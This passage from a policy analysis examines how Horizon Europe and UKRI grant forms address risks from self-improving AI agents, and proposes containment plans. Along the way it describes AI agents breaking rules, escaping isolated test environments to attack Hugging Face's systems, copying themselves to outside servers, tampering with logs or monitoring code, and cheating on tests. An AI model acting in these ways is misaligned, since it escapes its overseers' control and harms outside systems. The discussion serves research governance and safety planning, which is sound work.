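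The question about human decisions could have drawn out some of this. The self-training agent decides which data to collect and how to train the next model, which researchers would normally decide themselves. Read literally, the question applies, and the group would have to explain how humans will keep meaningful control. But the guide's examples are decisions about life, health, rights, the economy and politics, and the second half of the required answer is about informing the people affected. Most computer scientists would conclude that the question is about systems that, for example, approve loans or diagnose patients.

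Both projects are covered, but none of the AI questions mentions self-modification, containment, replication or the training of successors. Nor does the Commission's list of inherently problematic designs, which includes systems that risk deceiving people, disadvantaging them socially or causing them physical or financial harm.

### Whether the general questions are enough

A defender of the current questions could argue that they do not need to name every danger. Applicants must by law discuss all foreseeable ethics issues, and several passages in the guide are broad enough to cover a self-improving agent. A list of specific technologies would also go out of date quickly.

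The question about "plausible alternative uses" gives this argument some support. Someone could use a strong coding agent to write malicious software, so either group could reasonably answer "yes". A group that did so would then have to describe measures against harm that cover the research phase as well as deployment. But the question is about the effects of using a system. If an agent copies itself to an outside server, nobody is using it, and a group that thinks only about uses could miss this.

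The catch-all question is a better fit, because it lists "covert or deceptive AI" as an example. The agent in Tübingen that noted a rule and broke it hours later might count as covert, depending on how strictly one reads the word. The other examples, such as subliminal and addictive AI, concern effects on people who encounter a system, so an applicant could easily assume that the question excludes laboratory behaviour. A group that answers "yes" must write the full risk assessment.

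The form's "other ethics issues" item is for problems that the standard questions do not yet cover. The Commission gives examples from fields such as neurobiology, nanotechnology and the creation of androids and cyborgs. It wants applicants to raise new issues early so that it can help, and a self-training agent is the kind of development it had in mind. The form allows 1,000 characters, about 160 words, which is enough to state the concern and refer to a longer plan in an annex.

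Another item on the form covers "processes that may cause harm to humans". Reading "processes" to include training an AI model is a stretch, because the item belongs to the environment, health and safety category, for which the University of Ljubljana gives hazardous chemicals and biological agents as examples.

The defender's best support is an instruction at the end of the guide's AI questions. The European Commission tells applicants who cannot yet identify their system's risks to describe how they will detect, assess and address ethics issues as they arise. This suits self-improving agents well, since nobody can list in advance everything the tenth successor might do. The self-training group could promise to halt the agent after every round, test the new successor offline, including on whether it obeys restrictions, and have two named researchers approve it before it starts work. The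 promise would bind the group as part of the grant agreement.

The instruction is also easy to avoid, because applicants may instead explain why they need no such procedure. The Commission does not specify how often to run the checks, who should run them or what should make the group stop. A group could promise to "monitor the system regularly and discuss any issues at project meetings", which would describe a procedure but do little about an agent that breaks a rule overnight.

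A conscientious applicant has plenty of places to discuss containment. After the published results from Tübingen, a self-training group would also struggle to argue that its agent's disobedience was unforeseeable, and an alert reviewer could use any of these passages to send the proposal for a fuller assessment. The passages are a much weaker safeguard when applicants have not thought about the problem, because applicants have to bring it up themselves. The applicants whom Buljan and colleagues studied overlooked many issues even when specific questions prompted them. Two groups could tick the same boxes for the same self-training project and both fill in the form correctly, even if one submitted a detailed containment plan and the other wrote four paragraphs on bias and privacy.

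## Responsible innovation as UKRI asks for it

The core questions in UKRI's application form do not mention artificial intelligence, although individual councils can add questions. Applicants for most of its funding, whatever their discipline, answer the same open question about the ethics and wider effects of their work. They can use it to discuss risks such as an agent escaping from its test environment, but the question does not prompt them to.

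The question is based on responsible innovation, also called responsible research and innovation (RRI), which British academics and funders developed well before anyone ran agents of this kind.

### Ethics, integrity and responsible innovation

In its position statement on funding ethical research, UKRI defines research ethics as the moral and philosophical principles that govern how people should carry out research. They address possible harm to participants, research teams, animals, the environment and society. Research integrity is about researchers' conduct, above all whether they do sound work and report it honestly.

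UKRI's *Responsible innovation* page describes responsible innovation as a process that takes the wider impacts of research into account and goes beyond ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation. The process has three aims, which are to avoid unintended harm, to remove barriers to the spread of new ideas, and to get the full social and economic benefit from them. The last two aims are about getting innovations into use, so an applicant can write a good deal about responsible innovation without discussing potential harm.

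The self-training project raises a research ethics question about whether the agent may copy people's posts into its training data. The group would breach research integrity if it knowingly published a score that a successor got by cheating on its tests. Responsible innovation covers whether an agent with internet access should be training successors at all, and who else will copy the method after publication.

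In practice people blur these distinctions, and UKRI's own definition of research ethics includes harm to society. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UKRI council whose remit includes AI, looked at how universities were using its Impact Acceleration Accounts, which are funds for getting research into use. It found that many universities had dealt with responsible innovation through ethics, transparency or integrity, and encouraged them to think more broadly (EPSRC, 2021).

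### The AREA framework

EPSRC formally committed to a framework for responsible innovation in October 2013, after four years of work that Owen's *The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's Commitment to a Framework* describes. The council credits Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe, academics who study how societies govern science, for the framework, and the Economic and Social Research Council shared the cost. They wanted a way to proceed with research whose consequences nobody could yet know. Academic writing often names four principles of responsible innovation, which are anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. EPSRC turned them into the instructions anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA).

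Anticipating means describing and analysing the effects the research might have, intended or not. EPSRC wants researchers to explore possibilities that might otherwise go undiscussed, rather than make predictions. This approach suits the self-training project well.

Reflecting means examining the research's purpose, motives, assumptions and areas of ignorance. The self-training group might ask why its agent needs live internet access, or notice that it has assumed each successor will obey the same rules as its predecessor.

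Researchers engage by opening these issues to people outside the project. UKRI's examples of good practice include a public dialogue on quantum technologies and a citizens' forum on AI and automated decision-making. The group could use a similar forum to learn whether the public wants this kind of research, but participants would be unlikely to find weaknesses in a firewall. To find those, the group would need to engage security engineers and the people who run the computing cluster.

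The last step is to act, which means using the findings of the other steps to change the direction of the research. Without it, the other steps produce only written reflection. For example, if the group concludes that it cannot supervise an online agent overnight, it should redesign the experiment so that it doesn't have to.

Very little of the framework is compulsory. EPSRC recommends that all researchers show awareness of the principles and commitment to them. It expects them to work ethically and legally, think about their motives, consider the wider effects of their work, and talk to the public "where appropriate". It also expects them to report concerns to EPSRC and their university as these become apparent. Such reporting may be the most valuable expectation for a self-improving agent, since many of the concerns will only appear once the agent is running. EPSRC expects universities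 to support and encourage researchers who take this approach.

The council says it does not wish to be prescriptive. It says detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted in some fields and highly recommended or required in others. It does not list the fields, so a group working on self-improving agents has to decide for itself which kind of field it is in. EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* also offers "no prescriptive overarching checklist" for medical technology, where the risks are much better known.

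In return, EPSRC promises to watch for social, ethical and regulatory problems at the limits of current knowledge, and to alert government and regulators to them. It also welcomes requests for money within a research grant to explore responsible innovation. The self-training group could therefore ask EPSRC to pay for an outside team to test its containment.

### What applicants have faced since May 2026

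At the start of May 2026, UKRI began adding "structured research policy questions" to all new funding opportunities. The questions cover ethics and RRI, research security, and projects that count as overseas aid. They are mandatory for research and fellowship opportunities, and apply to other types of funding where relevant. In a webinar for university research offices, UKRI said the aim was safer, more ethical and more consistent funding decisions.

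In October 2025 the councils for biological and medical research issued a joint statement on research misuse. The University of Nottingham's *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes* reported that the statement would lead to a revised ethics and RRI section in the application form.

UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, last updated on 24 September 2026, contains the current wording. Under the core question, applicants set out the ethical or RRI implications of the proposed work. Those who think there are none must explain why. Assessors look for evidence that the applicant has identified and evaluated:

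- the relevant ethical and RRI considerations, including those that come from the topic and from the design and delivery of the project
- the wider implications of the work
- how to maximise its social, environmental and economic benefits
- how to minimise unintended harm, "such as research misuse or accidental harm"
- how to manage all of this throughout the life of the project

UKRI's requirement that applicants explain a "no" is a good one because it gives reviewers a reason they can disagree with. A Horizon Europe applicant can tick "no" beside an ethics issue and move on without giving a reason.

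The same section has additional sets of questions on research misuse, animals, human participants in health research, and genetically modified organisms, but none on AI. Applicants can indicate that a set does not apply to them. The code-rewriting group could do this for every set except the one on research misuse, which would leave it with that set and the open question.

The automated biology group would have more to fill in. If its equipment makes proteins by putting new genes into bacteria, as laboratories often do, the questions on genetically modified organisms apply, and UKRI wants those answers to complement the answer to the core question. The questions about organisms would cover what grows in the laboratory, but only the open core question leaves room to discuss a system that picks its own next experiment and revises its own methods. A group like this might well apply soon, because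 in September 2026 UKRI published a £5 million call for one-year projects that apply AI to problems in science and engineering, and gave designing experiments as one example of what AI can do.

One other part of the form, "Approach", could prompt applicants to describe a containment plan, because they must comprehensively identify the risks to delivery and explain how they will manage them. But a risk to delivery is something that could stop the project from succeeding, so an agent that copied itself to an outside server and kept improving might count as progress rather than a risk.

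### Who judges the answer

Expert assessment is one of the principles in UKRI's funding policy, last revised in March 2026. In an EPSRC competition, outside experts review the application first, and the applicant can reply to their comments. A panel then reads the reviews and the reply and ranks the proposals by how well they meet the assessment criteria, according to EPSRC's guidance for panel members (2021). The funding decision is based on that ranking (EPSRC, *Peer review panels*). For its open-ended grant schemes, EPSRC (2023) listed four panels: engineering, information and communications technology (ICT), mathematics, and physical sciences. A project on self-improving agents would most likely go to the ICT panel.

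UKRI staff assess the answers on research security before making an award, but peer reviewers assess the answer on ethics and RRI. The EU's arrangement is nearly the reverse, with separate experts handling the ethics. UKRI's reviewers see the technical plan and the ethics answer together, and they are likely to know how such agents work. If a reviewer asks whether the agent can edit its own monitoring code, the applicant replies in writing, and the panel sees both the question and the reply.

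However, there is no guarantee that any reviewer has thought much about ethics or safety. Reviewers usually come from the applicant's own field and may share its habits. If everyone in the field gives agents internet access, a reviewer may not think to question it.

It is harder to tell how much the answer counts, because UKRI's guidance on the core question sets no weighting or pass mark for it. Responsible innovation counted for little in the older application system. UKRI's *Standard calls*, guidance for EPSRC reviewers last updated in June 2023, listed it among many items under quality. The guidance called for specific comments on ethics where the applicant had ticked a box for animals or human participants. Neither box would have applied to the self-training project. The guidance also stated that research quality "will always be pre-eminent".

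Responsible innovation now has its own question with published criteria, which is a clear improvement, but panels ranking proposals must still trade one quality against another. If they judge proposals much as they did in 2023, a brilliant proposal with a thin ethics answer will usually beat a decent proposal with a careful one. The ethics answer would matter most near the cut-off, where small differences decide which proposals are funded.

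The position statement makes peer review important because UKRI gives no formal ethical clearance when it awards a grant. The organisation that does the research is responsible for detailed scrutiny and approval, and UKRI's standard grant terms require applicants to take ethical issues to the relevant review body before starting any work that needs its approval. This works well for a clinical trial, because every university with a medical school has a committee to review it. But the self-training project, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, may not need a committee's approval, in which case the peer reviewers could be the only outsiders who examine the agent's containment.

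The statement also sets out eleven high-level principles for UKRI-funded research. Most concern people and animals: dignity, informed consent, fair partnerships, diversity, and the use of animals only where there is no alternative. Two would be useful to a reviewer of the self-training project. One is that research should minimise risk and harm. The other is that projects should clearly define and communicate lines of responsibility, which a reviewer could cite to ask who is on call when the agent runs overnight.

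Another of the principles calls for free access to research outputs as soon as possible so that others can reuse them, which could encourage a group to release a model too early. Under the statement, sharing must meet ethical and legal obligations and should be "as closed as necessary". But the specific reasons it gives for withholding something are intellectual property, commercial arrangements and national security. A group that wanted to keep a successor's weights private because it did not yet understand the model would have to rely on the general wording.

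### A weak and a strong answer

A weak answer from the self-training group might look roughly like this. The project has no human participants. The agent will collect text from the public web, and the group will filter out personal data and test each new model for bias. Training uses a lot of electricity, so the group will schedule it for times when the grid is cleanest. The research could make AI development cheaper, and the group will publish its code so that everyone benefits. Someone might misuse a capable model, so the licence will forbid harmful uses. Ethics will be a standing item at quarterly project meetings.

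All of that could be true, and it touches on every one of UKRI's criteria. But it barely mentions the agent, except as something that collects text.

A strong answer would begin with what the agent can do, listing the websites it can reach and confirming that it has no means of payment and no passwords for outside services. The monitoring software would run on a separate machine that neither the agent nor its successors can alter, and the cluster's administrators could cut the connection at any time. The group could promise, as on the EU form, to stop after each round until two researchers had tested and approved the new successor. It could also add tests in which breaking a rule would raise the successor's score. The group would also say in advance what would make it end the experiment, such as a successor that tries to copy itself or tampers with its logs.

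The answer would then address choices that engineering controls cannot settle, such as whether a stored copy of part of the web would do instead of live access, and whether the group should publish its results but not the successors' weights. The group could also budget for outside security testers to attack the system before the first run, and promise to tell EPSRC promptly if an agent did something the group had not foreseen in its plan.

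UKRI's wording supports all of this. Containment comes under "accidental harm", internet access under the design of the project, and the stop after each round under managing issues throughout the project's life. But applicants have to make those connections themselves, because neither the question nor the criteria mention autonomy, containment, self-modification or the training of successors. The question gives a group that already worries about its agent more room for a proper safety plan than the EU's items on bias and human decisions do, but it also lets a group without those worries submit the weak answer in good faith.

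EPSRC's 2023 guidance gave reviewers a practical way to tell the two apart. Where applicants asked for money for responsible innovation, reviewers had to check whether somebody was clearly responsible for each activity, whether the budget was adequate, and whether the group had built in ways to monitor progress. The weak answer fails nearly all of these checks because it commits no money and names nobody responsible. The current criteria for the ethics question do not include these checks, but reviewers can still apply them.

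### How far the idea has taken hold

In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects related to AI. They published the study in September 2026 through the Innovation Research Caucus, a research network with funding from the Economic and Social Research Council. The plan in the Innovation Research Caucus' *IRC Flex Fund Round 3* (2025) was to map the projects using Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database of what it funds, and to add case studies and workshops.

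Machine learning is still the most common approach in these projects, and older statistical methods remain important. Language processing, deep learning and, more recently, generative AI are spreading quickly. Concerns about responsible AI have become more visible, especially privacy and security, governance, transparency, trust, fairness and ethics. But Chen and colleagues found them "unevenly embedded", so researchers on some projects have acted on UKRI's encouragement much more than those on others.

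The study is only indirectly relevant to self-improving agents. It covers social scientists, many of whom use AI as a tool, for example to sort texts or make predictions, and such tools rarely need containment. A public database is also an imperfect guide to what researchers do. A project's public summary may leave out an excellent ethics answer, or mention fairness when the researchers do nothing about it. Nearly all of these projects must have applied before the structured questions were introduced in May 2026, so the results are best read as a baseline for the new form.

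Even so, the concerns that Chen and colleagues single out are close to those in the EU's guide, and they do not include losing control of a system. That is appropriate for most social science. But if computer scientists have picked up the same list of topics, the self-training group will probably write about privacy and fairness too, because responsible AI paragraphs normally cover them.

Chen and colleagues propose that UKRI evaluate responsible AI throughout a project, using six principles: the familiar four of anticipation, reflexivity, inclusivity and responsiveness, plus transparency and equitability. Evaluating throughout the project would help with agents that change, whichever principles are used.

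EPSRC's own framework has spread. In 2021 the council said its long-term ambition was to make responsible innovation "business-as-usual" for researchers. Doctoral students in EPSRC's training centres must take a course in it, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* page, and Glasgow supports all projects in its Impact Acceleration Account with responsible innovation. Many people who will run agent experiments over the next few years have therefore at least heard of AREA.

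In a pilot study, *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, researchers surveyed and interviewed EPSRC-funded scientists and doctoral students to investigate the framework's effect on their work. They noted that little empirical research had examined whether training in responsible innovation changes how people design things. That gap is surprising, since the policy dates from 2013. Interviews also have a weakness here, because people who have taken a compulsory course know what they ought to say about it.

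### Open questions and checklists

A question that every applicant must answer can easily become a formality. Colleagues share successful answers, and before long the answers resemble each other whatever the project. A language model can now write a fluent one in seconds. University guidance may add to the problem. The University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA* matches each step of the framework to existing university processes. Under "anticipate" it lists ethics review, impact, sustainability and a research risk profiler, and under "reflect" it lists equality and diversity, and research security. Such a guide helps busy researchers, but they may conclude that they have finished anticipating once they have submitted the forms.

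The usual reply is that a prescriptive checklist would become a formality even sooner, because people stop thinking once they have completed the list. The EU's experience supports this to some extent, since its applicants missed many ethics issues even when asked specific questions. Checklists also have to be updated, whereas UKRI's reviewers can start expecting better answers as soon as they read about an experiment like the one in Tübingen.

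UKRI does not seem to fully accept the argument that specific questions make applicants think less, since it has just introduced such questions on animals, health research and genetic modification. Presumably it knows what can go wrong in those areas and does not want to depend on applicants to raise it. A better reason for leaving AI agents to the open question would be that nobody yet knows the right things to ask. That was a fair argument when EPSRC adopted its framework, but it is weaker now that researchers have published accounts of what these agents do unsupervised. At least a few of the right questions are fairly obvious, such as who can stop the agent and what it can access.

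UKRI could settle some of this by experiment. It could give half the applicants in an AI call the open question alone and the other half the same question with a few prompts about autonomy and containment. Experts who do not know which applicants saw the prompts could then judge the answers.

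## Misuse, accident and harm without a misuser

Apart from the open question on ethics, UKRI's form has only one question about harm for a typical computing group, which is how someone could misuse its research. The EU also tells applicants to consider misuse. Both funders use pathogens as an example, which a terrorist might steal or a laboratory might release by accident. A self-training agent could also do damage that nobody wanted while running exactly where the researchers put it, and "misuse" describes that poorly.

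### What each funder counts as misuse

The European Commission's self-assessment guide has a section on misuse but no checklist for it. Applicants report it under whichever category of the ethics form fits, such as AI or health and safety. Anything to do with crime, terrorism or weapons goes in a separate security issues table.

The guide includes surveillance technology, work with vulnerable groups, and profiling that someone could use to harass or discriminate against people among the activities most vulnerable to misuse. It also includes materials, methods, technologies or knowledge that could cause harm "if they were released, modified or enhanced", and anything that could serve unintended and unethical purposes. The Commission suggests asking whether any of this could harm humans, animals or the environment if someone modified or enhanced it, and whether it could serve unintended purposes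 and if that would be unethical.

The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021), a separate guidance note on the guide's reading list, has a longer set of questions. One is whether technologies could do harm "by themselves or if modified or enhanced". The words "by themselves" matter a lot for an autonomous agent. Applicants should also ask whether their work could directly affect the security of individuals, groups or states, what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands, and whether any risk will outlast the project.

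In the note's first example, a laboratory reconstructs an extinct virus whose release, "whether accidentally or on purpose", might kill millions of people. So the Commission already counts an accidental release as misuse, even though it has no misuser.

The European Commission has also widened its idea of misuse. Its *Explanatory note on potential misuse of research*, written for Horizon 2020, addressed only misuse of research results. Under the 2021 note, applicants should also consider the risks of the planned research. The wider scope helps with self-improving agents, which can do damage during the experiment, before there are any results. However, the guide's section on the subject is still called "potential misuse of results".

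UKRI asks applicants on its form how their research could be misused and what they are doing about it. It defines the risk as the possibility that well-meant research could serve "harmful purposes", do damage after an "accidental release", or become "targeted for malicious intent". UKRI does not explain the last phrase, but presumably it means that someone steals from the project or attacks it. Applicants should consider all elements of the research, including tools and technologies. UKRI's only example is a medical study to cure a disease or deal with a pathogen or toxin.

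UKRI's separate policy for biology, the *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, covers research that might "cause harm through accidental release". The form instead refers to research that might be "used to cause harm through accidental release", which makes little sense because "used to" implies intent. This is probably a drafting slip, but a literal reader could conclude that the harm requires someone to misuse the research.

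In the appendix to the biological policy, UKRI defines "research misuse" with a passage from the start of the Commission's 2021 note. The passage says that well-meant research can still harm people, animals, the environment or security. UKRI left out the note's list of questions, so the British policy lacks the words "by themselves".

### Three routes to harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines which safeguards help. In the paper, misuse means that a user tells an AI system to do harm against its developer's wishes. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or systems interact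 badly and no single one is at fault. The paper covers harm on a scale that affects humanity, but most of these distinctions also apply to a university experiment.

A funder reading a grant proposal can work with three routes to harm: a person misuses the result, something gets out by accident, or the system itself acts against its operators' intentions. In the self-training project, a criminal might use a published successor to write malicious software. A researcher might put an untested successor online by mistake. Or the agent might break into somebody else's server to get more computing power for training the next model.

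Something similar to the last of these has happened. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents got onto the internet through a service they could reach from their isolated environments, and turned that service into an unauthorised message board. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days. About 700 of them joined in attacking the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Because the agents were in a cybersecurity test, they were probably readier to attack something than an agent collecting training data would be. But they had to break out to reach the internet, while the self-training agent would start with access to it.

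It is not always clear whether a system has misbehaved or made a mistake. The Tübingen agent, for example, may have broken its rule only because it could no longer see the rule. Shah and colleagues define what a system "knows" very broadly, so they might count this as misalignment, while others would call it forgetfulness. The funder does not need to decide which it was, because either way the group needs controls that work even when the agent does not follow its instructions.

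The difference between misuse and misalignment matters more, because a measure against one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They discuss future systems with general intelligence, but the same reasoning applies on a small scale. If the self-training group teaches each successor to follow instructions more faithfully, the successor is less likely to break the group's rules but more useful to a criminal who gets hold of it. An applicant who has dealt thoroughly with one risk may therefore have done nothing about the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both risks can be reduced together in principle, and recommend robustness, good governance and "AI control", which means limiting the damage a system can do even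 if it is misaligned.

### Whether "misuse" covers an agent that misbehaves

The table applies the two funders' wording to five things that could go wrong in the self-training project.

| Event | EU guide and note | UKRI's misuse question |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a published successor to write malicious software | Covered, though crime belongs in the security table | Covered ("harmful purposes") |
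| A researcher puts an untested successor online by mistake | Covered ("released") | Covered ("accidental release") |
| An outsider plants instructions on a web page that the agent reads | Probably covered, as an unethical use of the technology | Covered ("targeted for malicious intent") |
| The agent breaks into an outside server to get computing power | Covered by the note ("by themselves"), less clearly by the guide | Arguable |
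| The agent trains a successor on data it was told not to use | Not covered unless this leads to harm | Not covered unless this leads to harm |

The break-in is the hard case, but there is a good argument that it counts as misuse on the EU side. In the note, the Commission asks what a technology could do by itself, and does not require that a person do the modifying or enhancing. The purpose of the self-training project is to enhance its own technology over repeated rounds. The virus example also shows that unintended harm can count as misuse.

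When an agent breaks into a server to finish its task, the guide's wording is an argument against calling this misuse. The guide's section on misuse covers things that people could misuse "for unethical purposes", and here no person is pursuing an unethical purpose. The harms in the guide are to humans, animals and the environment, not to a company's server. The note's question about the security of "individuals, groups or states" supports calling the break-in misuse, if a company counts as a group.

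The wide reading fits the note better, but the guide could support either reading. Unfortunately, the standard clause in ethics reports tells grant holders to follow the guide, while the note is only on the guide's reading list. An applicant who reads only the guide could therefore defensibly report no misuse risk from the agent's own behaviour.

The best argument for including the break-in on UKRI's form is that nobody in the group intended it, so from their point of view it is an accident. UKRI also wants applicants to think about both their tools and their outputs. *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*, in which UKRI announced the question, says that researchers and reviewers should consider "scenarios beyond intended applications". BBSRC and MRC are the research councils for biology and medicine.

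A "release" suggests that something has escaped from a place meant to contain it. The word fits the code-rewriting project quite well, since its agent is supposed to stay in an isolated environment. It fits the self-training project badly because the group deliberately gave the agent an internet connection, so the agent can attack a server without escaping from anything. Most computer scientists asked how others could misuse their research, with a disease as the example, would write about criminals and published code.

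The break-in fits better under the open question on ethics, because UKRI mentions "research misuse or accidental harm" there and does not require a release. A self-training group would do best to describe its agent's possible misbehaviour under that question, and use the misuse question for thieves, criminals and people who tamper with web pages.

### The safeguards each funder suggests

Applicants whose research carries a risk of misuse must assess it, explain how they will prevent it and list the laws that apply. The European Commission's guide suggests extra safety measures such as compulsory staff training, design changes such as using dummy data, limits on dissemination such as publishing only part of the results, and an independent ethics advisor or board. The Commission's note adds physical security, classified reports, security clearance for staff and a project security officer. For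 research that could affect human rights, the note also mentions human rights experts, an impact assessment and "technological safeguards".

Nearly all of these measures control people. The self-training group could train its staff, hold back part of its results and appoint an advisor without restricting its agent. Of these measures, only changing the project's design could restrict the agent, by taking it offline or limiting what it can reach.

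The note's only AI-specific instruction is that every project developing or using AI "must" adopt ethics by design. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's other guidance, under which the method is voluntary. The method is also of limited use when an AI agent does the development.

UKRI suggests no safeguards for its general misuse question and leaves applicants to propose their own. This suits a group that knows what controls an agent needs, and recent research offers some good examples to follow. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is an environment in which an agent improves another AI system by changing its training data, its training settings and the software around the model. It is close to the self-training project, except that the agent works on a separate system, and Meng and colleagues have not yet tested whether the improved systems are better at making further improvements.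 With a budget of $500 per test, the best agent raised its target system's score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.67% to 50.33%, and on a mathematics competition from 31.67% to 97.78%.

The agent in this environment works in a small container without a graphics processor. To train a model, run a test or query another AI, it has to ask a separate service, which checks the request against the agent's permissions and remaining budget. The platform holds the passwords for outside providers, and the agent gets a single key for its run. The services keep their own records, so the researchers do not have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. When the budget runs out, any training in progress stops. In one run, the researchers also cut off the agent's access to the public internet.

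Meng and colleagues designed much of this to save agents from routine engineering work and to make comparisons fair, but it also works as containment. An agent that forgets or ignores a rule still cannot spend money it does not have or use a service its key does not give it access to. A self-training group could describe such a system in a paragraph on either funder's form, but neither the Commission's list nor UKRI's question would suggest it to an applicant who had not already thought of it.

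### UKRI's policy for biology

Biologists get much more detailed instructions from UKRI. The councils for biology and medicine published their first statement on misuse in 2015. They revised it because threats, public concerns and research had changed, particularly research in AI, machine learning and engineering biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms). UKRI last updated the policy on 2 June 2026.

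The policy applies to all biological and biomedical research that UKRI funds, wherever it takes place and whatever the type of funding. Read literally, this includes work that a university pays for from its block grant, which doesn't require UKRI's application form. The policy also covers research tools and technologies where they "intersect with" biology and medicine.

UKRI distinguishes research that someone could misuse from research that is "high risk" only because it might not work. Its examples of misuse risk include making a pathogen more severe, modelling how one spreads through the air, and giving unrestricted access to computational tools that could enable dangerous work. They also include developing fully synthetic microorganisms that can replicate themselves, but not developing software that can copy itself.

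Researchers must weigh risks against benefits when they first plan a project, and the expected benefits must "significantly outweigh" the risks. They should also consider what society would lose if nobody did the research, where the work will take place and which groups will benefit. The effort they put into managing a risk should be proportionate to its size.

Researchers also have to ask whether the risky approach is the only way to answer their question, and must explore safer experiments first where feasible. For instance, a virologist can study how a virus enters cells by using a pseudovirus (a harmless stand-in) or a virus that can replicate only in the laboratory.

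UKRI promises that declaring a misuse risk "will not prejudice funding decisions", and that it will fund such research if the safeguards and oversight are good enough. The promise is sensible because applicants who expect to lose a grant by declaring a risk will keep quiet about it. A declared risk must still have some effect, since reviewers have to consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicants have thought properly about alternatives, and must raise any concerns. The most natural reading is that UKRI will not penalise the declaration itself but may reject a proposal with a poor plan for managing the risk.

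For biology, UKRI has also described how it can act on reviewers' concerns before it awards funding. It can seek further expert advice, require a formal risk assessment before the research starts, or ask for assurances about particular safeguards. It can make funding conditional on a review by the university's safety committee or another suitable body, and it can add special conditions to the grant.

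### The automated biology project under this policy

One of UKRI's examples is "AI-driven experimental design without human intervention", which nearly describes the automated biology project. But UKRI lists it under computational technologies in "pathogen or toxin-relevant research", in the context of AI combined with engineering biology. A group that designs enzymes for washing powder could say that the example does not apply because its work has nothing to do with toxins.

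The group would be unwise to rely on this, because UKRI's examples are not exhaustive and its definition covers any biological research that could cause harm through misuse or accidental release. Some proteins are toxic, and a system that picks its own experiments could move towards one of them without anyone deciding that it should. Since the group cannot rule this out when it plans the project, it should assume the policy applies.

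The rule on safer alternatives would then require the group to explain why no human can intervene between rounds. Making and testing proteins often takes days, so a scientist could usually approve each new batch without slowing the work much. If so, the group could answer most of its scientific questions with human approval between rounds, and under the policy it should try that first. It might have a better case for removing that step if the research is meant to test how well a fully automatic laboratory works. Even then, it could start with proteins from a well-understood, harmless family.

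DNA screening by suppliers is another check that does not depend on the group's own judgement. UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, a web page that accompanies the policy, calls the screening of custom-made genetic sequences an "essential safeguard" and refers researchers to government guidance on it. A supplier that follows this guidance screens the AI system's orders, including those the system places after it has revised its own methods. The government also has expectations for people who make their own sequences on benchtop machines, but a group that did this would have to arrange the check itself. Screening may also miss a newly designed protein that does not resemble any known danger.

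UKRI's policy is much less specific about the AI system itself. It identifies experiments designed without human intervention as a risk, but gives no guidance on how a group should check the system's choices or handle a system that rewrites its own methods. A university safety committee would probably know much more about toxins than about software.

### Whether UKRI has an equivalent for AI

UKRI does not appear to have a similar policy for research on AI. Its policy *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* covers the use of chatbots to write or review applications. The policies and guidance on its responsible innovation page include the AREA framework, the general grant conditions and a guidance standard for companies.

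The nearest thing to a policy on these risks is UKRI's AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework, which says that deploying AI safely will require taking account of issues such as "alignment" and "malicious use". UKRI plans to direct more than £1.6 billion at the AI sector, and agentic AI is among the areas it wants to invest in. It also promises to help the projects it funds develop AI responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate". That could become the basis of a policy, but the framework does not say which projects would need the training or what it would cover.

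In early 2026, EPSRC offered a single consortium up to £40 million and two million hours of graphics processor time a year through UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* call, enough for experiments far larger than the self-training project. The lab must embed responsible innovation in its work and consider "bias, privacy, security and ethics" where appropriate. Applicants had 500 words for ethics, which was a secondary criterion, and had to show a commitment to making their data and code as open as possible. The call has no requirements on autonomous agents or on systems that improve themselves.

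A later call, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, closed in October 2026 and offers up to £10 million for research on explaining how AI systems work. Applicants must complete sections on animals, genetically modified organisms and people in health research, even if only to confirm that they are not using any. The form has no section on the risks of AI. The published questions also omit the separate question on misuse, although the open question still mentions misuse and accidental harm. The call asks for "high-risk" research, by which UKRI means research that may well fail. UKRI explained clearly to biologists that this is different from dangerous research, and the same explanation would help AI applicants.

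Biology has a policy that AI lacks, partly because biologists can refer to laws that list dangerous pathogens, to recognised levels of laboratory containment and to safety committees with decades of experience. AI researchers have no agreed list of dangerous experiments, but much of the biological policy does not depend on one. The self-training group could weigh benefits against risks when it plans the project, and try using a stored copy of part of the web before asking for live access.

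The promise about honest declarations would be just as easy to extend to computing groups, which may need it more. Biologists who admit that a protein might be toxic have a written assurance that the admission will not count against them, but UKRI's guidance on the general misuse question contains no such assurance for computer scientists who admit that their agent might attack somebody's server. They also know that a competitor with the same agent could answer the question by writing about criminals and licence terms instead.

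## Dual use, civil purpose and security screening

Both funders ask about security separately from ethics, and applicants easily confuse three ideas. In export law, dual use means that an item can serve both civil and military purposes. Horizon Europe's civil-use rule concerns the purpose researchers intend for their funded work. Research misuse concerns the harm that well-meant research could do.

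University guidance sometimes merges dual use and misuse. The Technical University of Denmark's *Research ethics in Horizon Europe* defines dual use as civilian technology that people can use for a military purpose or misuse "for criminal or terrorist purposes". A researcher who relied on that definition might worry about an export licence when the real risk is fraud.

A project can fit one description without the others, as three invented examples show.

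| Project | Dual-use item? | Civil purpose? | Misuse risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
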